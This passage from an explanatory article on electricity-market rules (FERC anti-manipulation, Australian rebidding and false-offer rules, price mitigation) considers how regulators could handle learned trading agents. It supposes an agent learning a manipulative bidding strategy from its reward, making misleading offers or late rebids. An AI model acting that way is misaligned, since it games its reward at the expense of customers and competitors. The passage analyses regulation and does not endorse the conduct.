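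In 2013 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million over its bidding strategies in California and the Midwest. FERC found that the subsidiary had made offers designed to collect supplementary payments far above market prices. The firm admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. Because people had devised the strategies, investigators could examine what those people intended.

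If an agent learned a similar strategy from its reward, there might be no such plan to find. FERC could instead look at what the firm knew. A developer who saw the strategy in tests and deployed the agent anyway would have trouble denying intent. A firm that ignored repeated warnings from the market monitor might be reckless. The case would be weaker against a firm that tested its agent carefully and stopped it as soon as the problem appeared. The case against a firm that never tested its agent falls in between. There seems to be no leading decision on a strategy that nobody wrote. Firms could be better off not testing their agents unless courts treat a failure to test powerful trading software as reckless.

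FERC also prohibits sellers from giving market operators inaccurate information unless they exercised due diligence to prevent errors. This rule doesn't depend on intent. It could cover an agent's offer of energy from an empty battery, but not a truthful offer at a high price.

### False offers and late rebids in Australia

Australia's main electricity market has no routine equivalent of American offer mitigation. Generators and batteries can offer power at any price up to a cap of more than A$20,000 per MWh, and a much lower cap applies after prolonged high prices.

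Revising an offer before delivery is called rebidding. A battery might offer 100 MW at A$60/MWh for 18:00, then raise the price to A$15,000/MWh a few minutes before. Competitors that need half an hour to start would have relied on the original offer and could not start in time.

In 2011 the Federal Court dismissed a case that the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) had brought against the generator Stanwell under an older rule requiring good-faith bids. Since July 2016, the rules have prohibited false or misleading offers. An offer counts as a statement that the seller will not change it unless relevant conditions change. It is misleading if the seller did not genuinely intend to honour it or had no reasonable basis for making that statement. Sellers must rebid as soon as practicable after conditions change, give a specific reason that the regulator can verify, and keep additional records for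 late rebids.

The "reasonable basis" test suits learned agents better than a search for intent. If a firm's records show that its agent withdraws cheap evening offers on nine days out of ten without a relevant change in conditions, the firm can hardly claim that it expected those offers to stand. However, forecasts change constantly, so software can find a new reason to rebid almost every five minutes. The AER would have to check whether the stated reason caused the rebid, for example by giving the agent the old forecast and seeing whether it still rebids.

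Another Australian rule requires sellers of frequency services to be able to deliver what they offer. In 2022, in a case brought by the AER, the Federal Court ordered the owner of the Hornsdale battery in South Australia to pay A$900,000. For several months in 2019, the owner had offered and been paid for frequency services that the battery could not fully provide. The rule would also apply to such offers made by a learned agent.

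### What limits and conduct rules can reach

| Rule | Main trigger | Must the authority prove purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| British constraint condition | Excessive benefit from a bid to reduce output | No |
| British condition for inflexible plants | Excessive benefit after a late cancellation | No |
| American offer mitigation | Pivotal supplier, or an offer far above its reference level | No |
| American anti-manipulation rule | Fraud or deception | Yes, or recklessness |
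| Australian rule on offers | False or misleading offer | No, if the offer had no reasonable basis |

Rules that don't require proof of purpose are easier to apply to learned agents, but most depend on a good estimate of cost. US mitigation also acts before customers pay, while Ofgem usually acts afterwards. The prospect of having to repay money can deter firms, but an agent whose reward doesn't include the expected penalty won't respond to it unless the owner changes the agent.

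Price limits also do little to prevent manipulation that involves no offer, such as charging a battery for one minute to raise the imbalance price. British and American rules restrict this by requiring large units to follow their schedules or dispatch instructions. Small batteries that these requirements don't cover have more freedom.

Agents can also cause harm without breaking any of the rules in the table. In an earlier example, 30 owners of 10 MW batteries all responded to a 100 MW shortage and created a 200 MW surplus. Without any three of them, the others could still have supplied 270 MW, more than the shortage required, so none would fail the American test. They made no offers that could be excessive or misleading, and each was trying to reduce the shortage. Central dispatch avoids this problem for the units it controls. For small batteries that react to prices on their own, an operator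 would need other tools, such as limits on how fast they change output or charges like Australia's for deviations that harm the frequency.
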